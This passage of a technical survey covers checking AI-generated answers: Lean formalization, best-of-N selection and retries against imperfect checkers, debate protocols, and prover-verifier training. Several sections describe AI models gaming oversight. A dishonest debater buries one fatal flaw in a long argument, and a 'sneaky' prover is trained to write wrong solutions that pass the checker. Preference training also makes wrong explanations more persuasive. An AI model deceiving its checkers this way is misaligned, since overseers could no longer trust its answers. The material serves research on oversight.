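The result is promising, but the test errors were of the same four kinds that the probes target. The method also relies on limiting the tools to 30 seconds per query, because any two theorems that Lean can prove imply each other. With unlimited proving power, the trivial theorem above would count as equivalent to the real one. The method may work less well on results that are already in Lean's library.

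Suppose 12% of provable statements are unfaithful and the error rates above also apply to them. Before any faithfulness check, the statement behind a proved answer has an 88% chance of being faithful. A pass from the model judge raises that to about 95% at best, and a pass from the probe method raises it to nearly 99%. In this example, possible errors in the translation limit confidence far more than possible errors in the proof.

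Some errors depend on unstated conventions. In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting 5 from 3 within them gives 0. Such conventions can change a theorem's meaning without making it look strange. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) links each phrase of the original to the matching part of the formal statement. A judge then assesses each link separately, using the surrounding definitions and any assumptions needed to settle the meaning. A person can do the same by hand for an important statement.

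A user can estimate how often a particular translator makes errors by adapting the method of *FaithformBench* (2026). The translator converts reasoning steps, most of them valid, and deliberately broken versions of the same steps into Lean. If Lean disproves the translation of a valid step or proves the translation of a broken one, the translator probably changed the meaning. The method needs no expert translations, but it gives only a minimum error rate because a weak prover finds fewer of these cases.

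### Learning executable checks from labelled answers

Many tasks have no complete formal statement, but a program can still test some of the properties that correct answers share. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a language model to find such properties. Given answers labelled correct or wrong, the model writes several small sets of Python checks. It then repeatedly examines the correct answers that a set rejected and the wrong answers that the set accepted, and adds, removes or rewrites checks. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the set that best predicts the labels. The final sets contain one to six checks.

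The table shows the best final set for each task. The scores are F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the checks accept. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers used in the search, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the others.

| Task | Before the search | After the search | On the other model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
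| AIME (competition maths) | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench (calling software functions) | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

The largest gain was 55 points, from 30.1 to 85.1, when GPT-5.4 wrote the checks for ComplexFuncBench. Those checks scored only 49.7 on the other model's answers, no better than before the search. The scores after the search are also optimistic, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured them on the same labelled answers that guided the search.

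These checks run without error, but their miss rate is far from zero because they test for signs of a correct answer, not correctness itself. If half the answers are correct, a set of checks that accepts 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones scores 80, and a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 4. A model also extracts the values the checks use, so an extraction error can produce a wrong verdict.

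The checks seem more useful for finding mistakes to fix. When GPT-4.1 could run them on a draft before answering, its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench, from 36.7% to 43.3% on AIME, and by 1.6 to 3.9 points on the other two tasks.

### What the proofs for 123 libraries show

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on many generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude proved that no input up to a set size could cause the failures these tests check for.

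EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points, the specific ways the fuzz tests call the libraries. The proofs show that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. They apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

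Formal proof improves greatly on testing, which can cover only a tiny fraction of a program's possible inputs. Anthropic's proofs about existing software run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs before the proof could succeed, so in those cases the guarantee covers the repaired version.

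The proofs don't establish that the libraries give the right results, since a library that always returned a wrong value could still satisfy the no-crash property. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks implicit rules about how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Ruling them out requires a specification of the right behaviour. According to OpenNET, the project did this in one case by proving that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that compression format.

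The proofs also don't cover other entry points or other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for a single complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in many ordinary computers.

In older verified software, the remaining bugs tend to be in the specifications or in code that the proof doesn't cover. HACL\*, a verified cryptography library, has been in use since 2017. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that the library's developers twice found errors in the specifications, and that users more often found bugs in the small pieces of unverified C code around the verified part. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof didn't cover.

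### Choosing which steps to check

A mechanical check is most valuable where an error is likely, the model checker would probably miss it, and the translation is easy to verify. The chance that a step is wrong and gets past the check is:

chance that the step is wrong × miss rate of its check

The table applies this to an argument with four steps. All the rates are invented.

| Step | Chance wrong | Missed by the model | Missed by a mechanical check | Undetected error with the model | Undetected error with a mechanical check |
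|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the question | 4% | 50% | Not possible | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Dividing the problem into cases | 5% | 60% | 30% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Proving an algebraic identity | 5% | 40% | 5% | 2.0% | 0.25% |
| Calculating a number | 2% | 20% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.02% |

The calculation is the easiest step to automate, but checking it mechanically removes only 0.38 percentage points of risk. Checking the identity removes 1.75 points, and checking the division into cases removes 1.5. If the three checks take about the same effort, the identity should therefore come first and the calculation last. The miss rate for the division into cases stays high because a translator can leave out the same case that the generator did. If the user checks all three mechanically, the total risk falls from 7.4% to about 3.8%, and more than half of the remaining risk comes from interpreting the question.

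Yin adds the seriousness of an undetected error to the decision. When an error would be serious, a mechanical check should be mandatory if a program can express the property completely, and a person should review the step if no program can, as with the interpretation of a question. For a low-stakes draft, an ordinary model check may be enough.

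## When answers are selected or written to pass the check

The confidence figures in earlier sections apply when the generator writes one answer, which is then checked. Many systems instead keep generating until an answer passes, or write dozens of answers and keep the one with the highest score. Developers also train models against checkers to write answers that pass. These practices can give users more correct answers, but they also give them more of the wrong answers that the checker misses.

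### Trying again until an answer passes

Suppose a generator solves a certain problem with probability *s* on each attempt, and a check passes correct answers at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*. An attempt is correct and passes with probability s·a. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − s)·b. Otherwise it fails, and the system tries again with the same chances as before. The first answer to pass is therefore correct with probability

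s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

This is Bayes' rule with *s* as the base rate, and the number of attempts doesn't appear in it. More attempts raise the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that a passing answer is correct.

In the standard case, 65% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones pass both checks. If the generator solves the problem half the time, the first answer to pass is 93% likely to be correct. If s = 0.01, the figure is only 12%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of delivering a correct answer is this share multiplied by the chance that at least one attempt passes. For s = 0.01, that gives:

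| Attempts allowed | Delivers a correct answer | Delivers a wrong answer | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 5.0% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 38.7% | 56.2% |
| 50 | 11.0% | 83.4% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 11.6% | 88.1% | 0.3% |

The checks nearly always reject a single attempt, but if the generator makes a hundred, the user almost certainly receives an answer, and it is usually wrong. The 5% false acceptance rate applies to every attempt, so even if the generator can't solve the problem at all, at least one of 50 attempts will pass 92% of the time. For the first answer that passes to be 90% likely to be correct at s = 0.01, the checks could pass no more than about 0.07% of wrong answers.

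### A late pass is weaker evidence

If *s* is known, an answer that passes on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. But users rarely know *s*, and repeated failures suggest that it is low. Suppose half of a user's problems are easy (*s* = 0.9), half are very hard (*s* = 0.01), and the user can't tell them apart. With the same two checks, an answer that passes on the first attempt is 92% likely to be correct. That falls to 35% if the first pass comes on the fifth attempt, and to 12% if it comes on the tenth. A system that retries in the background should therefore report how many attempts failed.

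In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this pattern in model-written programs. They used HumanEval's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. As they allowed more attempts, a growing share of the programs that passed the checker were wrong, because the models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts and only the hard ones remained.

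They also subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing cost nothing. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however often they tried, because their passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. Those models are old, but the ceiling applies to any generator whose wrong answers sometimes pass, because it follows from the formula.

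Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had more false positives, while Iyengar found the opposite with much of the same data, because they measured different rates. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, which rose from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. That share can be lower for a strong model, even though its mistakes are harder to catch, because it makes far fewer of them. For example, if the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and every correct program passes, then at Iyengar's rates about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

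### How much an unreliable checker costs

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how quickly the benefit of many attempts disappears as a checker gets worse. A small model solved 20.9% of GSM8K problems in one attempt. With 32 attempts and a perfect checker, it solved 77.2%. When the researchers flipped 10% of the checker's verdicts at random, that fell to 53.1%, and with 30% flipped it fell to 28.7%. A majority vote without any checker reached 45.5%, which was better than using the checker with 30% of its verdicts flipped. A checker that tested only the format of the answer reached 21.3%, about the same as choosing at random.

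If the model had the same 20.9% chance of solving each problem, the first-pass formula would predict about 70% for the checker that errs 10% of the time. The measured figure was lower, at 53.1%, probably because 20.9% is an average that includes many problems the model almost never solves.

Random flips are fairly mild errors, since they don't favour any particular wrong answer. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems passed at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one therefore changed the share of problems solved by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA's harder science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine calls added 4.8 points with 64 attempts.

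The best cut-off also depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar tested a model that scored proposed repairs to real software. With one attempt, rejecting repairs that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because no second attempt could replace a correct repair that the model had rejected. A lenient cut-off worked better with two attempts, and a stricter one with four or more. These results count a missing answer as a failure, so someone for whom a wrong answer is worse than none would want a stricter cut-off for any number of attempts.

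### Choosing the answer with the highest score

*Best-of-N selection* has the generator write N answers and keeps the one the checker scores highest. As N grows, the chosen answer comes from an ever smaller group with extreme scores, so the result depends on how many of the highest-scoring answers are correct. A checker can be accurate on average but wrong about these answers. Beyond some point, selecting harder for a high score can then make the chosen answers worse, which is called *over-optimisation*.

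A check that selects answers well on one kind of problem can select them poorly on another. When Iyengar used Weaver's combined score to choose among 4 to 64 answers, the chosen answer was correct on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems. On GPQA, it was correct on only about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% when a single judge call was used.

A cut-off that works on ordinary answers can also fail on answers selected for their high scores. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) set cut-offs for small models' solutions to GSM8K problems to keep the error rate among accepted solutions below a target. Balaji then applied the same cut-offs to the highest-scoring of 32 solutions. One scorer used the model's internal activations, and the other used the probabilities the model gave its own words.

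| Model and scorer | Target error rate | Error among accepted, one solution | Error among accepted, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, activations | 10% | 9% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B, word probabilities | 10% | 8% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, word probabilities | 16% | 15% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, activations | 16% | 11% | 11% |

In three of the four cases, selection pushed the error rate past the target. The figures are rough, because the procedure found a usable cut-off in only 3% to 14% of repeated trials. In the first row, the accuracy of the selected solutions peaked when the system chose between two, and was 3.3 points lower when it chose among 32. In the last row, accuracy rose steadily by 7.7 points, so over-optimisation isn't inevitable with a good enough scorer.

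### Limiting over-optimisation

The most direct remedy is to measure the error rates under the same selection the system will use. If the system presents the best of 32 answers, the labelled cases should also be the best of 32. Balaji found that this made the target valid again, but in three of the four cases the new cut-off accepted 0.5% of answers or fewer. In the fourth, the share accepted rose from 9% to 22%, because selection had made the answers better.

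Users should also reset the cut-off whenever the generator changes. Iyengar used 19 scoring models to compare wrong answers from a stronger and a weaker Llama model. At a fixed cut-off, the stronger Llama model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19 scoring models. When Iyengar set a separate cut-off for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened with only 9, about what chance would produce. A pass-or-fail test has no cut-off to adjust, so users need to improve the test itself.

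In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-N selection gets worse once N passes a critical size, and designed a selection rule, InferenceTimePessimism, that does not. It picks among the candidates at random rather than always taking the highest-scoring one, favouring high scores but limiting how far the choice can move from what the generator would normally write. In a test on GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-N selection rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's accuracy did not fall.

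No selection rule can fully make up for a poor scorer. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method falls short of the best achievable quality by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

Here ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the generator's ordinary answers, and C measures how rare good answers are. Scoring errors that hardly matter when good answers are common can be serious when good answers are rare. For example, if only 1% of the answers are good, C is 100, and a scorer with an average squared error of 0.01 can lead to a loss of at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

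A simpler precaution is to keep one check out of the selection and run it once on the selected answer. That answer's original score is likely to be too high, because the system chose the answer for its high score, but the separate check doesn't have this bias. If its errors also differ from the first checker's, its result is real evidence of whether the answer is correct.

### Long arguments with one hidden flaw

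Training can have a stronger effect than selection because it changes which wrong answers the generator writes. For example, Zhu and colleagues found that a model's wrong explanations became more persuasive after preference training. Longer arguments have a further problem, which researchers first saw in experiments on *debate*, where two AI systems argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable person judges between them. Researchers hoped the judge could settle a large question by looking at only a small part of the argument, because the honest side would point to the flaw.

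*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people played both the debaters and the judge, mostly on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often produce a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was at fault. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

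*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with prime numbers. In its example, a very large number x is the product of two secret primes. A quick test can establish that x is not prime, but no known efficient algorithm finds its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that x is prime, divide the possible factors into intervals, and claim that each interval contains no factor of x. At least one of the claims about intervals is false, but finding out which would mean factoring x.

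Suppose exactly one of 100 intervals contains a factor, and nobody knows which. A calibrated checker that looks at each interval separately should give the claim that it contains no factor a 99% chance of being true. All 100 scores are reasonable, but the conclusion that no interval contains a factor is certainly false. Multiplying the scores gives 37%, which is far too high because the claims aren't independent. Adding the chances of error gives 100%, so Aksu's lower limit correctly offers no assurance. If the debate then continues into one interval chosen at random and splits it into 100 again, the chance of reaching the false claim falls to 1 in 10,000.

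Correct arguments can also be long and have no flaw that anyone can find, so a judge can't solve this by distrusting every such argument. A dishonest critic can always say that a correct proof probably contains an error somewhere. Inspecting individual steps may not help the judge tell a correct argument from a flawed one, because nearly every step in the flawed one is right too. Barnes and Christiano accept that a judge could probably see through the factoring case, since testing whether a number is prime is clearly easier than factoring it. They did not find a similar difference in difficulty in the physics arguments. Some of the honest arguments also had more than 20 or 30 parts before they were half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single part to reach the right verdict.

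They concluded that random inspection works only for arguments that are short or robust. If a single wrong step among 100 is enough to invalidate the conclusion, checking 30 steps at random finds it 30% of the time. If it takes ten or more wrong steps to invalidate the conclusion, the same inspection finds at least one of them more than 95% of the time.

### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own protocol, one system, the *prover*, gives an answer and an argument for it. The other, the *estimator*, only has to give the probability that each claim is true, and no one has to find the flaw.

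1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is right.
2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A program compares the estimator's earlier probability for the claim with what the new ones imply. If the prover bet in the right direction, it gains the difference and the estimator loses it. If the prover bet in the wrong direction, it pays.
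5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim, with higher stakes each time.
6. When the claims are small enough, a person judges the last one, and the final bet compares that judgement with the estimator's probability.

For example, the estimator might give a claim a 90% chance of being true and then give its subclaims probabilities that imply only a 60% chance for the claim. A prover that had already bet "too high" would gain 0.3 on average, before the stakes are applied.

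In the factoring case with ten intervals, the estimator can give each claim of "no factor here" a 90% chance of being true and add that exactly one of the ten is false, which is consistent with its view that x is not prime. The prover then needs to choose an interval where the estimator is badly wrong, but it can't locate the factor either. It will usually pick a true claim, for which the estimator was only 10 points too low. After another split, the error is about 1 point. The prover gains little from hiding the flaw, because the estimator can respond well enough by reporting its uncertainty.

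Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, an honest prover can earn at least a certain minimum on average, whatever the estimator does. A dishonest estimator has to contradict itself at some point or contradict the person at the end, and because the stakes rise, it then loses more than it gained earlier. Second, for any dishonest prover, some estimator with a limited amount of extra computation keeps the prover's average earnings roughly in proportion to how often its answers are right. Therefore, if training reaches the right equilibrium, the prover answers almost all questions correctly.

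These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The problem must break down into pieces that people can judge, and the protocol treats their judgements as correct.
- An honest prover must know the answer to every subclaim that the debate might reach.
- Each claim must split into only a few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's computation grows exponentially with their number. Going from two subclaims to ten multiplies one factor in the bound by more than 80 million.
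- The argument must be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with the claim that most studies find that a drug works, supposing that two thirds of them do. The claim would fail only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were wrong. If each favourable study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of failing, however the errors are related. By contrast, if a conclusion needs all of 100 steps to be right, a 1% chance of error in each could make it fail every time, as in the factoring example.

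Most mathematical proofs are of this second kind. When stability fails, the protocol still resists false arguments, but it may reject a proof that the prover knows to be correct. It therefore solves the obfuscated arguments problem only for claims that have much more evidence than they need. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims and debate the rest.

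*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol in June 2025, but an early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of the current paper's six authors found and fixed the error. The guarantees concern average behaviour over many questions, so winning a debate doesn't by itself give a probability that a particular answer is correct.

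There is little evidence on whether training reaches the equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model as prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The models did not become more truthful, and settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or gave no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can learn. They may be right, but their model was very small, and their rewards differed from the protocol's. For instance, the estimator learned to match the verdicts of a larger model instead of playing against the prover. The experiment is a reason not to assume that the theory works in practice, but it is only a weak test of the protocol.

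### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also use pressure to convince a checker to make correct solutions easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this at OpenAI with two models from the GPT-4 family and school-level maths problems with known answers. The larger model wrote solutions and the smaller one checked them. Each round of training had two stages:

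1. The checker learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from all the earlier rounds.
2. The larger model practised two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the checker. In the "sneaky" role, it earned them for wrong solutions that did so.

The sneaky role exposes the checker's weaknesses, and the checker is trained on them in the next round. Over the rounds, the checkers became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate.

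Kirchner and colleagues then asked people to judge solutions in limited time. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although the training had used only a small model as the checker. They judged the sneaky solutions less accurately, because the flaws had become subtler. People's pass rates in the first-pass formula therefore rose for both the correct solutions and the deliberately wrong ones. This means the method helps users only if they can be sure their model is in the helpful role. The experiment doesn't show how well people would judge the helpful model's unintended mistakes, which matter most to an ordinary user.

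Training a model to write checkable solutions also made it less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer, but people found that model's solutions harder to evaluate. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference in accuracy a *legibility tax*. It shrank in later rounds but did not disappear. The method also needs training problems with known answers, which are the problems where people least need help checking solutions.

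### Checks that bound the risk for any answer

Later work has looked for checks that protect users when they use an answer, regardless of how the generator was trained. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe one such approach, *self-proving models*, which must get a fixed checking program to accept each answer. In their own protocol, a person questions a model about one claim, and only checks with a known maximum chance of passing a false claim count as evidence. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed and rejects it at the first failure. This keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen limit, however the model answers.

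The limit holds because the model can't predict the user's random choices. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets 50 requirements. If the schedule breaks only one of them, checking a requirement at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. Reducing the risk of a false acceptance to 1% would take 228 random checks, so it is easier to check all 50 requirements once. A single flaw in a long argument is just as hard to find with random checks.

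People also make mistakes when carrying out the checks, so each extra check is another chance to reject a true claim, as with false alarms in a long solution. Zhang and colleagues replaced the person with a second model and tested this version on two sets of difficult questions. Answers that the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. A model's verdict has no known limit on its error rate, so it doesn't meet the protocol's main condition.

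Some problems allow much more efficient random checks. Zhang and colleagues use Freivalds' test, which checks a claimed product of two large matrices (tables of numbers) without redoing the multiplication. The user multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of 0s and 1s and compares the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time, wherever the error is. It passes five independent tests at most 1 time in 32, and 20 tests at most 1 time in a million. Even if the generator were right only 1% of the time and kept trying until a product passed all 20 tests, that product would be at least 99.99% likely to be correct.

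## Setting a rule for accepting, rejecting or escalating

Few checks come with a known error rate, as Freivalds' test does. For most, users have to measure the error rate against a *strong check*, the costly judgement that they treat as the truth, such as expert review or a real-world test. They can then set a rule for which answers to accept, which to reject and which to escalate:

1. Collect answers from the actual generator on the kind of problem it will face, and give each one the strong check.
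2. Run the whole pipeline on these answers, including any retries, votes or selection. Count how many wrong answers it accepts and how many correct ones it rejects.
3. Use some of the labelled answers to turn the pipeline's score into a calibrated probability, and test the result on the others.
4. Choose a high cut-off for accepting and a low one for rejecting, and escalate the answers in between.
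5. Once the system is in use, keep giving the strong check to a random sample of accepted answers.

### How many labelled answers a claim needs

Suppose the pipeline accepts none of *n* wrong answers. If its false acceptance rate is *r*, the probability of this result is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/n. The user can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. To claim a rate of at most 1% with this confidence, the user must test the pipeline on 299 wrong answers and see no false acceptances. For a rate of at most 0.1%, the number is 2,995. If the pipeline accepts one wrong answer, these numbers rise to 473 and about 4,700.

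The wrong answers also have to be independent. Ten wrong answers to each of 30 problems may contain little more information than one wrong answer to each.

The user can use the same wrong answers to set the cut-off at the highest score among them. With 299 wrong answers, the user can again be 95% confident that at most 1% of similar wrong answers will score above the cut-off. *E-valuator* sets its cut-off in this way, but uses successful runs instead of wrong answers because it limits false alarms. As with panels of checkers, if the user chooses the best of several scorers based on these answers, that scorer needs to be tested on new ones.

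The user still has to convert this rate into the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 1 minus the result of the first-pass formula in the previous section. The table gives that share for a pipeline that accepts a fraction *b* of wrong answers and 65% of correct ones, as the two checks do in the standard case.

| Answers correct before checking | Accepted answers that are wrong, if b = 1% | Accepted answers that are wrong, if b = 0.1% |
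|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.17% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 5% | 23% | 2.8% |

The user can also label a sample of accepted answers to measure directly what share of them are wrong. If none of 300 is wrong, the share is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. When the generator is good, this takes far less labelling than measuring how often the checks accept wrong answers. If the generator is right 95% of the time, finding 300 wrong answers takes about 6,000 labels. But the directly measured share applies only to the mix of problems in the sample. The user can combine the two error rates with a new base rate, as long as the checks work equally well on the new problems.

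### Errors in the labels

These calculations treat the strong check as perfect. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with reference solutions by experts. At first they marked several answers from the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, as wrong. After consulting the experts, they found that in all but one of these cases Astra's answer was correct and the reference solution contained a subtle error. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. After the final runs, they also found that two questions did not fully specify their conventions, so they had to allow for more than one answer.

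(Even with perfect labels, one error in 50 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%.)

Label errors can outnumber real mistakes when the generator is strong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists trace the causes of 308 apparent errors on six physics tests. Flawed questions or reference solutions caused 194 of them, and graders that failed to recognise a correct answer caused 95. Only 19 were the model's mistakes. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

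Only 19 of those 308 answers were clear mistakes, so even a checker that rejected all 19 could have a false acceptance rate as high as 15%.

When a correct answer is mislabeled as wrong, the checker looks worse than it is, because a good checker will usually accept that answer. If 1% of 300 answers labeled wrong are actually correct, a pipeline that accepts 65% of correct answers will accept about two of those three. The user will then rarely see the zero false acceptances needed to claim a false acceptance rate of at most 1%. Rechecking every accepted answer that was labeled wrong fixes most of this problem.

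Missing a wrong answer is the more dangerous reviewing error, because it makes the pipeline look safer than it is. If reviewers miss a share *m* of the wrong answers among those accepted, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/n to 3/(n(1 − m)). If they miss half and find no errors in 300 accepted answers, the limit is 2% rather than 1%. Reviewers may well miss a larger share of errors among accepted answers than among others, since these errors have already got past the checks.

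On four of the six tests, Ansari and colleagues re-examined only the answers marked wrong, so they could not find wrong answers that matched a wrong reference solution. A second reviewer should therefore also recheck a random sample of the answers marked correct, without seeing the first verdict.

### Turning the score into a probability

Logistic regression, mentioned earlier as a way to combine checks, can also calibrate a single score. It assumes that

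log-odds that the answer is correct = w × score + c

and uses the labelled answers to estimate *w* and *c*. With only two numbers to estimate, about a hundred labels can be enough, but only if the log-odds rise with the score in roughly a straight line. Zhang and colleagues tested this for their checker of medical diagnoses on 5,000 partly completed cases. When the checker compared each step with a clinical guideline, its accumulated score had a nearly straight-line relationship with the log-odds. When it relied on its own knowledge, the scores did not reliably separate correct diagnoses from wrong ones. Calibration can't make up for that.

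Their version of logistic regression also estimates how uncertain each probability is. For uncertain cases, the system consults more guidelines and compares the diagnosis with rival ones. With these extra checks, a randomly chosen correct diagnosis scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one more than 94% of the time for each of the three diseases. Checks like these can settle some doubtful cases before a clinician has to look at them.

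### Why the best rule has two cut-offs

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an easily computed score is calibrated, the best rule rejects answers that score below one cut-off, accepts those above a higher one, and escalates the rest to a strong check.

The reason is easiest to see with prices. Let *w* be the calibrated probability that an answer is correct. The expected cost of each choice is:

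- escalating: the price of the strong check
- accepting: (1 − w) × the cost of accepting a wrong answer
- rejecting: w × the cost of rejecting a correct answer

The user should choose whichever of accepting, rejecting or escalating has the lowest expected cost. Suppose that an expert review costs $20, accepting a wrong answer costs $1,000, and rejecting a correct one costs $100. The user should then accept an answer if it is more than 98% likely to be correct, because a 2% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected cost of $20, the same as a review. The user should reject it if it is less than 20% likely to be correct, because a 20% chance of losing $100 also has an expected cost of $20. Answers between these thresholds should go to the expert.

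In the standard case with even odds, an answer that passes both checks is 93% likely to be correct. This is below the upper cut-off, so the rule escalates it. The rule also escalates answers with conflicting verdicts, so the expert sees 68% of all answers. It rejects those that fail both checks. If accepting a wrong answer cost only $200, the upper cut-off would fall to 90%, and the expert would see only the 33% of answers with conflicting verdicts.

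If the score isn't calibrated, the cut-offs are in the wrong place. A pipeline that scores answers at 99% when only 95% of them are correct would accept them without review, at an expected cost of $50 each instead of $20.

To reduce the expert's work, a calibrated score must also be *sharp*, which Kiyani and colleagues define as often close to 0 or 1. Suppose half of all answers are correct. A checker that always outputs 50% is calibrated, but the rule would escalate every answer. A calibrated checker that gives 99% to a quarter of the answers, 1% to another quarter and 50% to the rest would halve the number of reviews.

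### Adjusting the cut-offs during use

Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that doesn't need a calibrated score. The user chooses a limit for each of the two error rates, and the algorithm adjusts the cut-offs as strong checks show which answers were right.

The rule escalates every answer that scores between the cut-offs for rejecting and accepting, plus a small random share of the rest. Without these random checks, a system that accepted nearly everything would get almost no feedback, so the checker could become much worse without anyone noticing.

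Suppose that at most 5% of wrong answers may be accepted. Each time a strong check finds a wrong answer, the upper cut-off rises by 0.95 of a fixed step if the answer scored above it, or falls by 0.05 of a step if the answer scored below it. These movements balance when 5% of wrong answers score above the cut-off. If only a random one in ten high-scoring answers is checked, each wrong answer found among them moves the cut-off ten times as far, to account for those left unchecked. A similar rule moves the lower cut-off to limit false rejections.

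With high probability, neither error rate exceeds its limit by more than a margin that shrinks as cases accumulate. This guarantee holds without assumptions about the problems, the generator or the quality of the checker.

But that margin can be large. With a step size of 0.05, random checks on one answer in ten, and 95% confidence, Kiyani and colleagues' formula gives a margin of 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and 3 points after 100,000. Actual errors were much closer to the limits. On three difficulty levels of a mathematics test, with both limits at 5%, the final error rates were between 4.3% and 5.3%. Kiyani and colleagues used different step sizes for different tests, so a user might need some trial and error to do as well.

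In the Sudoku test, a model filled in one digit at a time, and the strong check could reject any digit. The table shows how many puzzles the model solved.

| Rule | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both limits at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both limits at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both limits at 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

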